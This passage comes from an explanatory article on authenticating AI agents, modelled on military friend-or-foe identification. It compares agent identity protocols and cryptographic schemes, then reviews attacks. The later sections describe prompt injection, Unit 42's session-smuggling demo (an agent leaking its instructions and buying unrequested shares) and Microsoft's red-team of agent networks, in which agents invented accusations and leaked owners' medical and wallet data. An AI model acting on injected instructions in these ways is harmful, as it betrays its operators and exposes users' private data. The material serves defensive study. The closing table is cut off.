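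An agent's requests can reveal more than a person's browsing. Flanagan compares visiting several airline websites with telling an agent to find a flight that accommodates a medical condition, fits a budget and gets the traveler to a job interview without their employer finding out. From the website visits, the airlines might learn only that the person is planning a trip. If the agent passes on its instructions to prove its authority, the airline could learn about the medical condition, the budget and the interview.

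Companies have secrets of this kind too. Suppose a manufacturer's purchasing agent asks six suppliers for the price of copper, and its credential gives the manufacturer's name and the task, "40 tonnes by March". Each supplier then knows how much copper the manufacturer needs, and by when, before making an offer. The manufacturer's own agents can use the task to decide what the purchasing agent may do, but revealing it to anyone else weakens the company's position. The identification patterns of the aircraft supplying the partisans had a similar drawback, because they helped the Germans as much as the Allies.

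Leaving out names doesn't prevent tracking if the agent uses the same key everywhere. A clinic, an airline and a recruitment agency that each receive the same public key can match their records to a single customer. Flanagan is particularly concerned about identifiers that let services connect a person's activities, as advertisers already do with web browsing. An agent can use a different key for each service, but whoever certified the keys may still be able to connect them.

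Agents can at least restrict who gets an answer. The stock agent could identify itself only to agents with a certificate from the manufacturer, and because it doesn't have to stay silent, it can demand fresh proof. If *B* questions *A*, they can authenticate each other like this:

*B* → *A*: *N*₁

*A* → *B*: *N*₂

*B* → *A*: certificate of *B*, signature of *B* on *N*₂

*A* → *B*: certificate of *A*, signature of *A* on *N*₁

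*A* checks *B*'s signature before sending its own certificate. This makes a recorded question useless, because *A* has just chosen *N*₂. To prevent relays, the signatures should also cover the connection.

*B* still has to show its certificate before it knows who *A* is. TLS has the same limitation. The current version, TLS 1.3, encrypts certificates so that an eavesdropper can't read them, but the server shows its certificate first, so anyone who connects can read it. This is harmless for a public website, but an agent working on a confidential takeover may not want to tell every stranger which bank it works for.

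### Secret handshakes

*Secret Handshakes from Pairing-Based Key Agreements* (Balfanz, Durfee and colleagues, 2003) describes a way for two parties to confirm that they belong to the same group without either having to reveal its membership first. In the paper's example, a CIA agent will reveal her affiliation only to a genuine CIA server, and the server will reveal its own only to CIA agents. Both find out if they both belong to the group, but if either doesn't, neither learns whether the other is a member.

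The group's administrator has a secret number *t*. Each member gets a pseudonym, such as *A*, and a matching secret, *t*·*H*(*A*). Here *H* is a public function that turns a pseudonym into a point on an elliptic curve, a mathematical structure common in cryptography. The method also uses a pairing, *e*, a function that combines two points into one value, and for which it makes no difference which of the points somebody has multiplied by *t*. Alice and Bob, whose pseudonyms are *A* and *B*, can therefore each calculate one side of this equation:

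*e*(*t*·*H*(*A*), *H*(*B*)) = *e*(*H*(*A*), *t*·*H*(*B*))

Alice uses her secret and Bob's pseudonym to calculate the left side, and Bob uses his secret and Alice's pseudonym to calculate the right. Each sends only a hash of the result and the random numbers they have just exchanged, then checks the other's hash. An outsider who receives Bob's hash can't calculate the value behind it, so the hash looks like random digits and doesn't show whether Bob is a member.

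A successful handshake proves membership only to another member. It also gives the two members a shared key for their conversation, so an impostor who relays the handshake can't read or alter what follows. But if the two agents keep talking, somebody watching the network may guess that the handshake worked. An enemy who steals one member's secret can also shake hands with other members to find out who they are.

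The administrator can trace a handshake because they know which member has which pseudonym. Proving to anyone else what happened is harder because, as with any shared key, either party could have invented the whole record.

Pseudonyms also become identifiers if members reuse them, so the original scheme requires a new one for each handshake. A pool of 1,000 agents that each make 500 handshakes a day would need 500,000 new pseudonyms daily. Later schemes let members reuse their credentials.

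### Group signatures and anonymous credentials

A group signature proves the signer's membership to anyone, including outsiders. *Group Signatures* (Chaum and van Heyst, 1991) describes a system in which any member can sign on behalf of the group and anybody can check the signature with a single public key. The checker can't tell which member signed, but in a dispute the signature can be "opened" to identify the signer. In many later versions, an authority with a special key opens the signature.

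With a group signature, the manufacturer's purchasing agent could prove to a supplier that it belongs to an industry buying pool of 200 companies, without revealing which company it works for. How well this hides the company depends on what else the supplier knows. If the supplier knows that only five of the 200 use copper, a request for copper narrows the possibilities to those five.

Anonymity also removes one defence against reflection. A group signature doesn't name the signer, so the challenger can't use the name to recognise a wingman's answer. Agents can still use channel binding, which exposes a relayed answer no matter who signed it.

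The holder of the opening key can identify everyone in the group, so members have to trust that holder. Designers can split the key among several organisations so that none can open a signature alone, but this slows investigations when an agent does something harmful.

Anonymous credentials can go further and leave nobody able to identify the holder. Chaum proposed such credentials in *Security without Identification* (1985), building on his earlier invention of the blind signature, in which an issuer signs a message without seeing it. Suppose an issuer publishes two numbers, *e* and *n*, and keeps a third, *d*, secret. The numbers are related so that raising a value to the power *e* and then to the power *d* gives the original value back, as long as all the arithmetic keeps only remainders after division by *n*. (This *e* has nothing to do with the pairing above.) A member picks a random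 token *m* and a random number *r*, and the two exchange:

member → issuer: *m*·*r*ᵉ

issuer → member: (*m*·*r*ᵉ)ᵈ = *m*ᵈ·*r*

The member divides by *r* and is left with *m*ᵈ, which is the issuer's signature on *m*. Anybody can check it by raising it to the power *e*. The issuer knows it gave this member a token, but it has never seen *m*, so it won't recognise the token when somebody uses it. Anyone who gets hold of the token can use it, and a service has to accept each one only once.

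*An Efficient System for Non-transferable Anonymous Credentials with Optional Anonymity Revocation* (Camenisch and Lysyanskaya, 2001) describes a credential that its holder can use repeatedly without ever showing it. The holder instead gives a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the checker that a statement is true without revealing anything else. An agent could prove that some issuer has authorised it to spend £500, and nobody could connect the proof with the agent's earlier purchases, even if the issuer and the shops compared records. Optional anonymity revocation lets a designated authority identify a holder in agreed circumstances. Without it, a victim of fraud would know only that the culprit had a valid credential.

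Copying is a bigger problem when nobody can tell holders apart. If an operator puts one anonymous credential into a thousand agents, or a thief steals it, the services receive only valid proofs. *How to Win the Clone Wars* (Camenisch, Hohenberger and colleagues, 2006) describes a scheme that allows each credential a fixed number of anonymous uses in a given period. If somebody exceeds the limit, the extra uses reveal whose credential it was. This would suit a website that accepts anonymous agents but wants to limit how many requests each operator can send.

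### Privacy and tracing

The case for tracing agents is strongest when they can cause losses. Flanagan's examples are an agent that exceeds a travel budget, buys something its user told it not to buy, or discloses confidential information. Deciding who should pay requires knowing which parties were involved, what authority they had and what they did. The manufacturer also needs to know which of its agents sent a harmful request so that it can cancel the right certificate. Agents that could recognise one another without their operators' knowledge would make oversight harder.

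A record detailed enough to settle every dispute about a personal agent would also show its user's illnesses, debts and job applications. Somebody could steal it, sell it or demand it in court. The user would face these risks from the first day, even if no dispute ever arose.

Group signatures offer a compromise, but its effect depends on who can open them. If the manufacturer holds the opening key for its own agents, it can trace all of them, while outsiders see only that they belong to the company. A supplier cheated by one of those agents would have to ask the manufacturer to identify the agent, and the manufacturer might not want to. An independent body holding the key would have less reason to refuse, but it could identify agents from every company it served.

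An agent also doesn't need to prove the same things for every request. Reading a public price list shouldn't require any proof of identity, and a website can ask for an anonymous credential with a daily limit to prevent overload. For a £50,000 payment, the bank can reasonably insist on a signature that leads back to whoever authorised the payment, but it doesn't need to know what else the agent has been doing that day.

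## Published identity schemes for AI agents

Programs have proved their identities to one another in data centres and on websites for years, and engineers are now adapting those methods to AI agents. Most of the resulting schemes identify an application, a server or a company. A few recent proposals come closer to IFF by having one agent challenge another.

### Agent Cards

The Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol gives agents from different companies a common way to send each other tasks. Google published it in April 2025 and soon handed it to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects. *Agent Identity*, an online guide, cites an April 2026 announcement that more than 150 organisations support A2A.

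An agent that accepts tasks through A2A publishes an Agent Card, a file that lists its name, provider, network address, skills and login methods. The identity on a plain card is self-declared, since the card's author can enter any name. If the manufacturer's purchasing agent downloads a supplier's card from the supplier's own website, TLS at least confirms that the card came from that site. It doesn't confirm this for a card that arrives through a catalogue or from another agent.

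Since version 0.3, released in July 2025, the A2A specification has let publishers sign their agent cards. The reader looks up the publisher's public key and checks the signature, which shows that somebody with the private key signed this exact text. Signing is optional, so an agent that accepts only signed cards will reject some honest partners.

Even a signed card is more like a fixed code than an answer to a challenge. It stays the same until the publisher changes it, and an impostor can present an exact copy. The card reliably gives the reader an address to contact and a login method to expect there. It describes only the agent that receives tasks. The agent that sends a task has to log in by one of the methods listed on the card, which can range from a password-like key to mutual TLS.

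A signature doesn't make the card's contents true, either. *AgentDID* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis by the security firm Trustwave, which found that a malicious agent could win most of the tasks on offer by misrepresenting its abilities on its card. The agent didn't have to impersonate anybody, so a signature would only have confirmed which agent made the false claims.

### Permission for an application

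The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, connects agents to tools and data, such as a company's files or its payment system. Its authorisation rules build on OAuth, the standard that lets one website use a person's account on another. Under the November 2025 version, when an application contacts a protected service without permission, the service identifies the login server to use. The application sends its user there to log in and approve the request. The login server then issues a token, which the application includes in every later request. The service must check that the token was issued for use with that service.

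The token shows that a user has given an application permission, but not which agent inside the application sent the request. The evidence for the application's own identity may also be weak, because an application can register by sending the login server a name it chose itself. A newer option ties the application to a web address that its developer controls. If the manufacturer's staff and a competitor's staff use the same application, a service can tell them apart only by their user accounts. MCP also makes authorisation optional.

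Most MCP tokens are bearer tokens. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post from August 2026, warns that neither bearer tokens nor static API keys (fixed passwords for programs) prove identity. Developers often leave them unprotected in configuration files and logs. NIST also notes that when people give agents their own passwords, a service can't tell whether the person or the agent made a payment. MCP has a feature that lets a service ask the user for more information in the middle of a task. Despite the protocol's warning against using it for sensitive information, NIST points out that somebody could still use it to ask for a password.

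NIST proposes giving each agent its own identifier and credentials, bound to the user or system that operates it. It names OAuth and SPIFFE as suitable starting points for companies that control their own agents.

### Identities for running programs

Programs in a data centre often start and stop too quickly for people to assign them passwords. SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, gives them credentials automatically. In SPIRE, the best-known software that implements it, each machine runs a small helper program. The helper first proves to a central server which machine it is on, for instance with a document the cloud provider has signed.

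When the stock agent's software starts, it requests an identity from the helper without needing a secret. The helper uses the operating system to identify the process that made the request, its user account and its container. If these details match an entry that the manufacturer has registered, the software gets a private key and a certificate for a name such as "stock-agent" within the manufacturer's domain. The certificate typically lasts an hour, and the helper replaces it before it expires. An agent that restarts several times a day therefore doesn't have to wait for a person to approve a new key.

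Two programs with such certificates can connect by mutual TLS. Each signs a record of the handshake, which includes fresh random numbers from both sides and the values that determine the connection's keys, so an attacker can't impersonate either program by replaying an old handshake or relaying a live one. This is the closest equivalent to a modern IFF exchange that operators can already install, and it secures the first three premises. SPIFFE also lets two companies' programs recognise each other's certificates.

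SPIFFE offers signed tokens as well, for networks where equipment between the two programs interrupts the TLS connection, but these are bearer tokens.

The names can be too coarse for AI agents. Identical copies of a program normally share a name, which is reasonable for a hundred web servers that do the same job, but a hundred copies of an agent may have different instructions, files and customers. The fourth premise, that only authorised members hold the keys, depends on the operator's list of programs and on the security of the machines.

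### Signed web requests

Web Bot Auth is a method for agents to sign their requests to public websites, which may not recognise their employers' certificates. The operator publishes its public keys in a standard place on its website. The agent signs each request, and the signature covers at least the domain of the site it is visiting, the time of signing and an expiry time. The request also includes the location of the operator's keys, so the site can fetch the right one and check the signature. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent began signing its requests this way in 2025, and Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, checks such signatures.

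The operator's control of a domain takes the place of a certificate from an issuer. A valid signature shows that the request came from software holding a key listed on the operator's website. Anyone can register a domain and publish keys there, so the signature is useful only to a site that already knows which domains it trusts. A friend-or-foe check could use a very short list of trusted domains. For example, the manufacturer's internal websites might accept only requests signed with keys from the manufacturer's own domain.

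The site sends no challenge, which saves time but makes freshness depend on clocks. An eavesdropper can repeat an intercepted request to the same site until it expires, unless the site keeps track of the nonces that signatures may include. The signed domain prevents one kind of relay, in which a dishonest shop passes a visitor's signed request on to a bank.

### AgentDID

AgentDID, which Xu and colleagues published in April 2026, lets one agent question another it doesn't know without a central login service. It uses decentralised identifiers (DIDs), a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard for names that their owners create themselves. AgentDID records these names on the Ethereum blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain jointly.

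A controller, such as the manufacturer, sets up each agent with two pairs of keys. The agent signs everyday messages with one pair, and the other is only for administrative changes such as replacing a lost key, so a thief who steals the everyday key can't take over the name. Issuers then examine the agent and sign credentials about it. To check which model the agent runs, an issuer sends it a new prompt and looks for a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the model's text that anyone can detect with public information. The issuer also tries the agent's tools and runs standard tests of its abilities. One sample credential records an overall score of 0.785 on AgentBench, a set of tasks for agents.

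When a verifier *V* questions an agent *A*, the exchange is:

*V* → *A*: *N*

*A* → *V*: credentials of *A*, signature of *A* on the credentials and *N*

*V* looks up *A*'s public key on the blockchain, then checks the signature and the nonce. It also checks that each credential comes from an issuer it trusts, has a valid signature, is about *A*, and hasn't expired.

AgentDID then tests the agent's current state. In the readiness probe, the agent might have to summarise a new piece of text, look up the date with one tool and compute the text's hash with another, all before a deadline. The verifier can check the hash by computing it itself, and it uses a language model to judge the rest. In the context check, both agents compute a hash of their conversation so far, and the agent being tested signs its result. If the hashes differ, one of the agents has lost or changed part of the conversation.

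The researchers tested the system on an Ethereum test network with agents running on Alibaba's Qwen models. Over 100 registrations, recording a name took an average of 15.37 seconds and would have cost $0.88 at the previous year's average prices. Each credential took up 1.23 kilobytes. The identity check took about 6.5 seconds, nearly all of it spent waiting for the blockchain and the network. The readiness probe took about as long because the verifier had to wait for the language model. The context check took less than a second, and hashing even a 10-million-token conversation took only milliseconds.

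The whole procedure took about 13.5 seconds, whether one pair of agents ran it or 50 pairs ran it at once. Throughput rose from 0.07 to 3.25 completed checks a second. This is encouraging, but Xu and colleagues aim to handle millions of agents, and a test with 50 pairs can't show how the system would perform at that scale. By comparison, a Mode 4 interrogator sends 250 challenges a second, so a series of 20 takes less than a tenth of a second. A 13.5-second delay would be acceptable for most agents when they first meet, but not before every message. Registration could also be expensive for an operator that starts many short-lived agents. Registering 10,000 a day would cost about $8,800 daily.

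AgentDID secures the first two premises. The fourth premise depends on trust, although the paper's subtitle calls the authentication "trustless". Anyone can register a name for $0.88, so a name alone doesn't show whose side an agent is on. The stock agent would need to see a credential from the manufacturer, and the security proof assumes that issuers and controllers do their jobs correctly.

The third premise is the weak point. The signed answer contains the verifier's nonce, but the checks that Xu and colleagues list don't cover the intended recipient or the connection. An impostor could therefore forward the nonce to the real agent, as the MiGs did in the South African story, and return its answer. The proof covers forged signatures, forged credentials and a corrupted name registry, but not this kind of forwarding. The readiness probe doesn't help much, because forwarding a message adds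 a fraction of a second to a task that takes several seconds. Naming the recipient in the signed data, which the W3C's formats allow, would fix most of the problem.

The state checks also do not show that an agent is loyal. An agent working for an enemy can still summarise a text and compute a hash. The context check covers only what both agents can see, so it misses any private instructions.

### The OpenA2A draft

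Fane's *OpenA2A Agent Identity Protocol (AIP)* (2026) proposes an exchange even closer to textbook IFF. The August 2026 version is an individual Internet-Draft, a document anyone may submit to the IETF. It isn't a standard, and no IETF working group has adopted it.

An identity provider, *S*, keeps a record of each agent's public key and supplies the challenges. If the stock agent *B* wants to check the order agent *A*, the messages are:

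*B* → *S*: request to check *A*

*S* → *B*: *C*, *A*, *N*, *t*₁, *t*₂

*B* → *A*: *C*, *A*, *N*, *t*₁, *t*₂

*A* → *B*: signature of *A* on *C*, *A*, *N*, *t*₁, *t*₂

Here *C* is a challenge of 32 random bytes, *N* is a nonce of 16 random bytes, and *t*₁ and *t*₂ are the times when the challenge starts and stops being valid, five minutes apart. *B* then makes five checks in order and rejects the answer at the first failure:

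1. The signature is valid under the public key that came with the answer.
2. That key is the one on record for *A*.
3. The challenge hasn't expired.
4. Nobody has already used the nonce.
5. The challenge came from an identity provider that *B* trusts.

The second check is needed because an impostor can make a new pair of keys, sign the challenge and enclose the matching public key, and the signature will be valid. Fane notes that such an answer "proves possession of some key, not of the agent's bound key". Published test cases let programmers confirm that their software rejects a wrong key, an expired challenge and a reused nonce.

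None of those test cases is a live relay. Fane's argument that a signature made for one questioner is useless to another, because each questioner's challenge is different, is correct for recorded answers. But an impostor facing *B* can pass *B*'s challenge to *A* while it is still valid, and *A* cannot tell from the five signed fields who is really asking. Including *A*'s name does stop the reflection trick, in which a different friend answers.

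The draft's identifiers have a similar weakness. Each is the first eight hexadecimal digits of a hash of the agent's public key, which allows about 4.3 billion values, as many as the 32-bit car remotes had. Among 77,000 agents, two would probably share an identifier by chance. The second check limits the damage because it requires comparing the whole key with the one on record, but the provider has to notice when a new agent's identifier is already taken.

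For the fourth premise, providers must be able to suspend an agent or permanently revoke its identity. Authorities that issue the draft's portable credentials also keep a public log, which they can add to but not quietly delete from. If a thief created a credential with a stolen issuing key, it would either be missing from the log or appear there for others to find. When an agent changes its key, however, the old one stays valid for seven days by default, which is convenient for routine changes but far too long if the old key was stolen.

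The draft also has an entry for an agent's type, such as "claude" or "gpt", but forbids using it for security decisions because nobody verifies it. Providers instead calculate a trust score from 0 to 1. Successful signature checks make up 25% of the score, and being available, completing tasks and having no active security alerts make up 15% each. Consistency with past behaviour counts for only 3%, and ratings from people for 2%. An agent with no marks for either, but full marks for everything else, would score 0.95, which puts it in the top level and makes it eligible for payments. The draft partly compensates with a security alert and a 5% deduction when a provider detects a change in behaviour. The score still mostly rewards reliability, which a hostile agent can maintain for a long time.

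### Agent Trust Infrastructure

The system in Nguyen and Husain (2026), in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, published that November, is for agents whose organisations work together. An agent's identifier is the hash of its public key, so the agent can't choose it freely and nobody else can use it without the private key. But anyone can generate a new key. The identifier alone therefore shows only that the same keyholder has returned, and ATI adds further checks, which it arranges in five "planes":

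- Identity compares the signature on a request with the sender's identifier.
- Trust checks that the sender's organisation has certified it.
- Attestation compares an agent's model, tools and standing instructions with approved versions.
- Policy checks every attempt to read or change a database.
- Accountability keeps a signed log.

Each organisation runs its own certificate authority, with no common authority above them, and partners exchange public keys in advance. An authority may certify only its own organisation's agents. If attackers took over a supplier's authority, they could certify fake agents of the supplier but not of the manufacturer. The manufacturer could then refuse all of the supplier's certificates. The sender signs its request instead of answering a challenge.

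Nguyen and Husain simulated eight organisations, each with the same five agents in roles such as admissions and financial aid. They wrote 14 attacks, each in five wordings, and ran every wording three times on five language models, for up to 75 trials per attack. The attacks involved two of the organisations. Five language models judged whether each had been stopped, and four of the judges were also among the models under test. The judges agreed on 96% of their votes. These are the results for ten of the attacks:

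| Attack | Stopped without ATI | Stopped with ATI |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider without a key asks for a student's grades | 20% | 100% |
| Sender uses an expired certificate | 54% | 100% |
| Authority certifies another organisation's agent | 75% | 100% |
| Somebody swaps the agent's model | 0% | 100% |
| Somebody changes the agent's standing instructions | 27% | 100% |
| Sender resubmits a completed transaction | 15% | 75% |
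| One organisation tells another to change its records | 15% | 71% |
| Compromised agent asks for confidential data | 44% | 67% |
| Data contains hidden instructions | 51% | 52% |
| Two offices' private data go into one file | 31% | 32% |

Across all 14 attacks, the share stopped rose from 43% to 84%. For three of them (the expired certificate, the wrong authority and the changed instructions), the researchers ran only the trials without ATI and those with the decisive check, and inferred the remaining figures from the design. Across the other 11, the share rose from 40% to 80%. The researchers treat swings of 10 to 25 points without an obvious cause as noise, so the result for the compromised agent is weak evidence of an improvement.

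The perfect scores are expected, because a request without a signature always fails a signature check, however persuasive its wording. Without the checks, the outcome depended on whether the model refused. Two models never resisted the hidden instructions, while another did so 93% of the time. The models, which included GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, were also old by late 2026, so the figures without ATI are a poor guide to current agents.

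The checks interfered little with normal work. Agents completed 92% of normal tasks with ATI and 91% without it, and checking a request took about 174 microseconds. That is far less than AgentDID's 6.5 seconds, but the ATI figure excludes network time, which made up most of AgentDID's total.

The simulation left out the network because it ran as a single process on one computer. The same program made and checked each signature, so an attacker could not intercept a connection or relay an answer. Nguyen and Husain didn't measure what happens when somebody presents a certificate without its private key, although they argue, surely correctly, that the check would fail. The certificates' expiry dates were outside the signed data, so somebody who could edit a certificate could postpone its expiry. The attestation results also assume that the machine has not been compromised, since a compromised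 machine could report the approved model while running another.

ATI's most original feature lets an organisation check what a partner's agent is running. The partner's authority writes the approved model, tools and instructions into the agent's token, and the agent's machine sends a signed report of what is running now. The researchers examined similar open-source tools in October 2026, including Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, and found none that let an outside organisation do this. The software they released includes the feature, but the simulation tested only the simpler case in which an organisation checks the agent receiving the request. The feature would expose an intruder who had altered a partner's agent, but it would do little against a dishonest partner, who controls both the list of approved versions and the machine that reports what is running.

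### The standards work

*Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper edited by Tobin South for the OpenID Foundation in October 2025, concluded that existing frameworks can handle simple uses of agents. It left harder questions for later, including how to give agents their own identities and how agents should pass authority to one another. Five months later, the OpenID Foundation told NIST that the identity systems agents depend on were "still maturing" and that users and agents expected more of these systems than they could deliver.

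Those comments answered a broad request for information about securing AI agents, but NIST also has a separate project on agent identity. In a February concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), NIST asked industry basic questions, such as how a company might identify its agents and what information about them is essential. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the listing for a conference talk. The law firm Hogan Lovells notes in *Shaping the future of AI security* that the project doesn't aim to cover outside agents from untrusted sources, though later stages may. This is a fairly small problem for friend-or-foe checks, because an air force also gives keys only to its own side and its allies. But it leaves companies without guidance on the agents of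 customers and suppliers, which they know least about.

The August post, NIST's first in a series based on those responses, argues that companies should build on established standards before inventing new ones. Its conclusions about consumers' agents are more tentative, because a shop has little control over them and may not be able to tell an agent from its user. The FIDO Alliance, which develops replacements for passwords, is in the early stages of developing credentials that would tie an agent to its user. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) followed on 27 October with design principles for systems that manage agents' identities.

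IETF working groups are standardising parts of these schemes. One group, formed in 2025, is responsible for Web Bot Auth. Another, WIMSE (Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments), is writing rules for how programs prove their identities across different companies' systems. During 2026 it was working on a format for the programs' credentials and another for proving that a program holds the matching key. ATI's released software uses both. A January 2026 draft on agent-to-agent authentication, submitted to the IETF by individuals, is an attempt to identify which existing standards agents can use and where the gaps are.

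Individuals have also submitted several complete protocols for agents, some of which share an abbreviation. Fane lists three other drafts called AIP. One of them, Singla's *Agent Identity Protocol*, also uses decentralised identifiers and adds signed chains that show how one agent passed authority to another. Two agents that both support "AIP" may therefore be unable to check each other's credentials.

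### The schemes and the five premises

The table compares what each scheme does for the five premises when its software works as described. It covers SPIFFE in its stronger form, with mutual TLS.

| Scheme | Right key | Fresh answer | From the party questioned | Only members hold keys | Acting for its own side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed Agent Card | Yes, for the card's text | No | No, anyone can copy a card | Depends on the publisher | No |
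| MCP authorisation | Login server's key only, with bearer tokens | Until the token expires | Names the recipient, but a thief can use the token | Depends on the login server | No |
| SPIFFE with mutual TLS | Yes | Yes | Yes | Short-lived keys, if the machines are secure | No |
| Web Bot Auth | Yes | Until the signature expires | Names the site visited | Depends on the operator | No |
| AgentDID | Yes | Yes | Open to relays | Depends on the issuers | Tests readiness, not loyalty |
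| OpenA2A draft | Yes | Yes | Stops reflection, open to relays | Revocation and a public log | Trust score, mostly for reliability |
| Agent Trust Infrastructure | Yes | Blocks most repeated transactions | Not tested over a network | Certificates and revocation | Limits some harmful actions |

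## Verified agents that act against their own side

An agent can pass every cryptographic check in these schemes and still be working for an outsider. Air forces can't verify a pilot's loyalty with cryptography either, but they have less need to. Pilots occasionally defect, but an enemy can't normally make them do so by radio message. The transponder is even harder to influence, because it responds only to a few fixed kinds of question. An AI agent works from text, so anyone whose text reaches it may be able to change what it does.

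### Prompt injection

Prompt injection means putting text where a language-model agent will read it, so that the agent follows the writer's instructions instead of its operator's. The text may be in an email, a web page, a document or a message from another agent. This can work because a language model receives its operator's instructions, its user's request and any documents as one sequence of text. Developers train models to give priority to the operator's instructions, but the software doesn't enforce this, so models sometimes follow the injected instructions.

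Suppose a customer emails the manufacturer to order 40 desk lamps and adds, "Please also tell me how many lamps your other customers ordered this month." The manufacturer doesn't give out such figures, so its order agent should ignore the question. But the order agent treats the question as part of the job and asks the stock agent. It signs its request, sends it over a mutual TLS connection, and passes all the stock agent's identity checks. The stock agent supplies the figure, which the order agent includes in its reply to the customer.

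The first four premises are true here, and even an attestation would correctly show that the order agent was running the approved model with its approved instructions. The customer may not have meant any harm. But the agent was carrying out an outsider's request against its operator's wishes, so the fifth premise is false.

The order agent's identification as a friend may be false only briefly. If the agent keeps no memory between emails, it may handle the next one exactly as the manufacturer would want. Unlike a pilot who defects, who generally stays defected, an agent can change sides and change back within a minute while using the same key.

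### A hostile partner in a long conversation

A hostile agent can hold a conversation with another agent and adapt to its replies, while a single email gives an attacker only one chance to mislead it. In October 2025, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described a technique it called agent session smuggling. One agent asks another for help over the A2A protocol, and the helper uses the open conversation to slip in its own instructions before delivering the answer.

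Unit 42 demonstrated this with two agents. A user asked a financial assistant about an investment portfolio and then requested a briefing on the AI market. The financial assistant passed the second request to a research assistant that an attacker controlled. The research assistant asked a series of apparently harmless clarifying questions, and in answering them the financial assistant gradually disclosed its standing instructions, its tools and the user's earlier conversation. Its log contains 17 entries between the briefing request and the final answer, but an ordinary chat window would have shown the user only the briefing.

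In a separate test, the research assistant's extra instructions led the financial assistant to buy ten shares that the user hadn't asked for. The user still received the news summary.

These tests show that the attack is possible, but not how often it would succeed. Unit 42 had not seen anyone use it outside the laboratory, and in the share purchase test the researchers assumed that the attacker already knew which tools the financial assistant had. They found no flaw in A2A itself. They think any protocol that lets agents remember a conversation carries the same risk if the agents trust their partners by default. They consider the risk lower where one administrator controls all the agents. The manufacturer controls its own three agents in this way, but an email from a customer would still expose them to text from outside.

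A signed Agent Card would not have protected the financial assistant, because the hostile party was the genuine research assistant and the card would have confirmed its identity. Unit 42 recommends signed cards to prevent impersonation, but acknowledges that they can't stop somebody from subverting a trusted agent. A stockbroker who challenged the financial assistant before accepting the order would also have received a valid answer, because the order really did come from the customer's agent.

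### A platform with a hundred agents

The damage can be greater when many agents communicate with and influence one another. Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes test attacks on a live internal platform with more than 100 agents. Each agent acted for a person and ran on one of several OpenAI models, from GPT-4o to versions of GPT-5. A timer activated the agents every few minutes. They posted on forums, sent direct messages, traded goods and voted on one another's posts, and they had been building reputations for weeks.

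In one test, the attacker persuaded a reputable agent to post a false warning that another agent was behaving suspiciously, then nudged a few others to support it. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents. The agent that posted the warning wrote 108 of them, and others invented evidence, such as a claim that the target had been "probing for access permissions". One agent called the thread "a vibes-based witch hunt" and got more downvotes than upvotes. The attacker never posted anything, and the first agent's owner had neither written nor approved the warning.

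Readers who checked a signature on that warning would have found it genuine. It would have confirmed that the post came from a member in good standing, which was why they were inclined to believe it.

Another test targeted private information. The attacker told one agent, Charlie, that it was the "onboarding buddy" of another agent, Bob, and asked it to report on Bob's setup. From this short instruction, Charlie wrote a friendly questionnaire. Over five messages, Bob revealed its owner's disability accommodation, medical schedule, preferred pharmacy and emergency contact, and Charlie passed them on. Bob had no way to tell that the attacker had prompted the questions.

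Microsoft Research also sent one agent a message that asked it to disclose its owner's private wallet data and forward the same instructions to another agent. All six agents in the test group complied. The message kept circulating for over twelve minutes and led to more than 100 language model calls, which the owners paid for. It stopped only when the agents reached their action limits.

Better credentials might have prevented one of the attacks. Three accounts with official-sounding names contacted agents about an audit that didn't exist, and each named the other two as people who could confirm it. Many agents handed over information, and one added text from the attacker to its own standing instructions, so the effect could outlast the conversation. Another agent refused to cooperate, writing that several accounts agreeing with each other did not amount to a credential. All three accounts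 had registered in the normal way, so a membership credential would not have exposed them, but they could not have shown a credential that only the real audit department could issue.

Some agents became more careful without being told to. One wrote a privacy manifesto that became a top post, and other agents later repeated its language when they refused attacks that had worked before. This is encouraging, although the manifesto spread in much the same way as the false warning. The tests are case studies without control groups, and Microsoft Research doesn't report what share of agents each attack would fool. The models are no longer the newest. Still, the tests show that agents can do harm on an outsider's behalf even when everyone correctly identifies them.

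### The Binance theft

Thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance on 29 October 2026, after using one of the company's own AI tools in the attack. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the exchange's incident report. In June, an engineer on the team responsible for Binance's wallets downloaded a developer tool that contained malware. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and reset the engineer's credentials, but the attackers had already learned who the engineer's colleagues were. In September they approached another engineer, who was looking for a new job, and after several interviews sent him a coding test that contained malware.

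On 20 October, the attackers used this second engineer's computer and an internal AI tool to take over two wallet developers' systems. Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that signs payments from Binance's wallets. Within four minutes, they had emptied five wallets of 233 million units of the currency XRP. They were still taking money nearly four hours after the first theft, according to AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026). The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea denied it.

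The security executive Ori Segal told The Jerusalem Post, in *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, that the only new element of the attack was the use of the victim's AI. The other steps were all familiar, and "none of it required a model," he said. They included a fake recruiter, reused credentials and an overly broad permission for deploying software.

Constantin doesn't explain what the attackers had the tool do. They may have misled it with text, or simply used it from the engineer's computer as the engineer could have. The case is therefore ambiguous evidence of prompt injection, and better evidence that whoever controls a member's computer can use an internal tool. The final theft depended on stolen credentials, so the fourth premise had also failed.

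### How models come to trust a partner

Checking everything a colleague does takes a lot of work, and language models, like people, tend to check less when a colleague proves reliable. Chen (2026) measured this in *Trust Between AI Agents* using an escape-room game. Four agents each solve a puzzle that gives one part of a password. To escape, one of them has to volunteer the complete password, and a wrong password kills the volunteer. An agent can pay a coin to check a teammate's part by solving that puzzle itself. If nobody volunteers in a round, the game eliminates an agent at random.

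In each run, the same model played three of the agents. The fourth followed a script that determined when its answers would be right. Chen compared the number of checks with those by the same model when it remembered nothing from earlier games. A drop therefore reflected what the model had learned about its teammates, not its natural level of caution. These are the average numbers of checks per game:

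| Model | No memory of earlier games | Teammate always right | Change | Teammate wrong in first game only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
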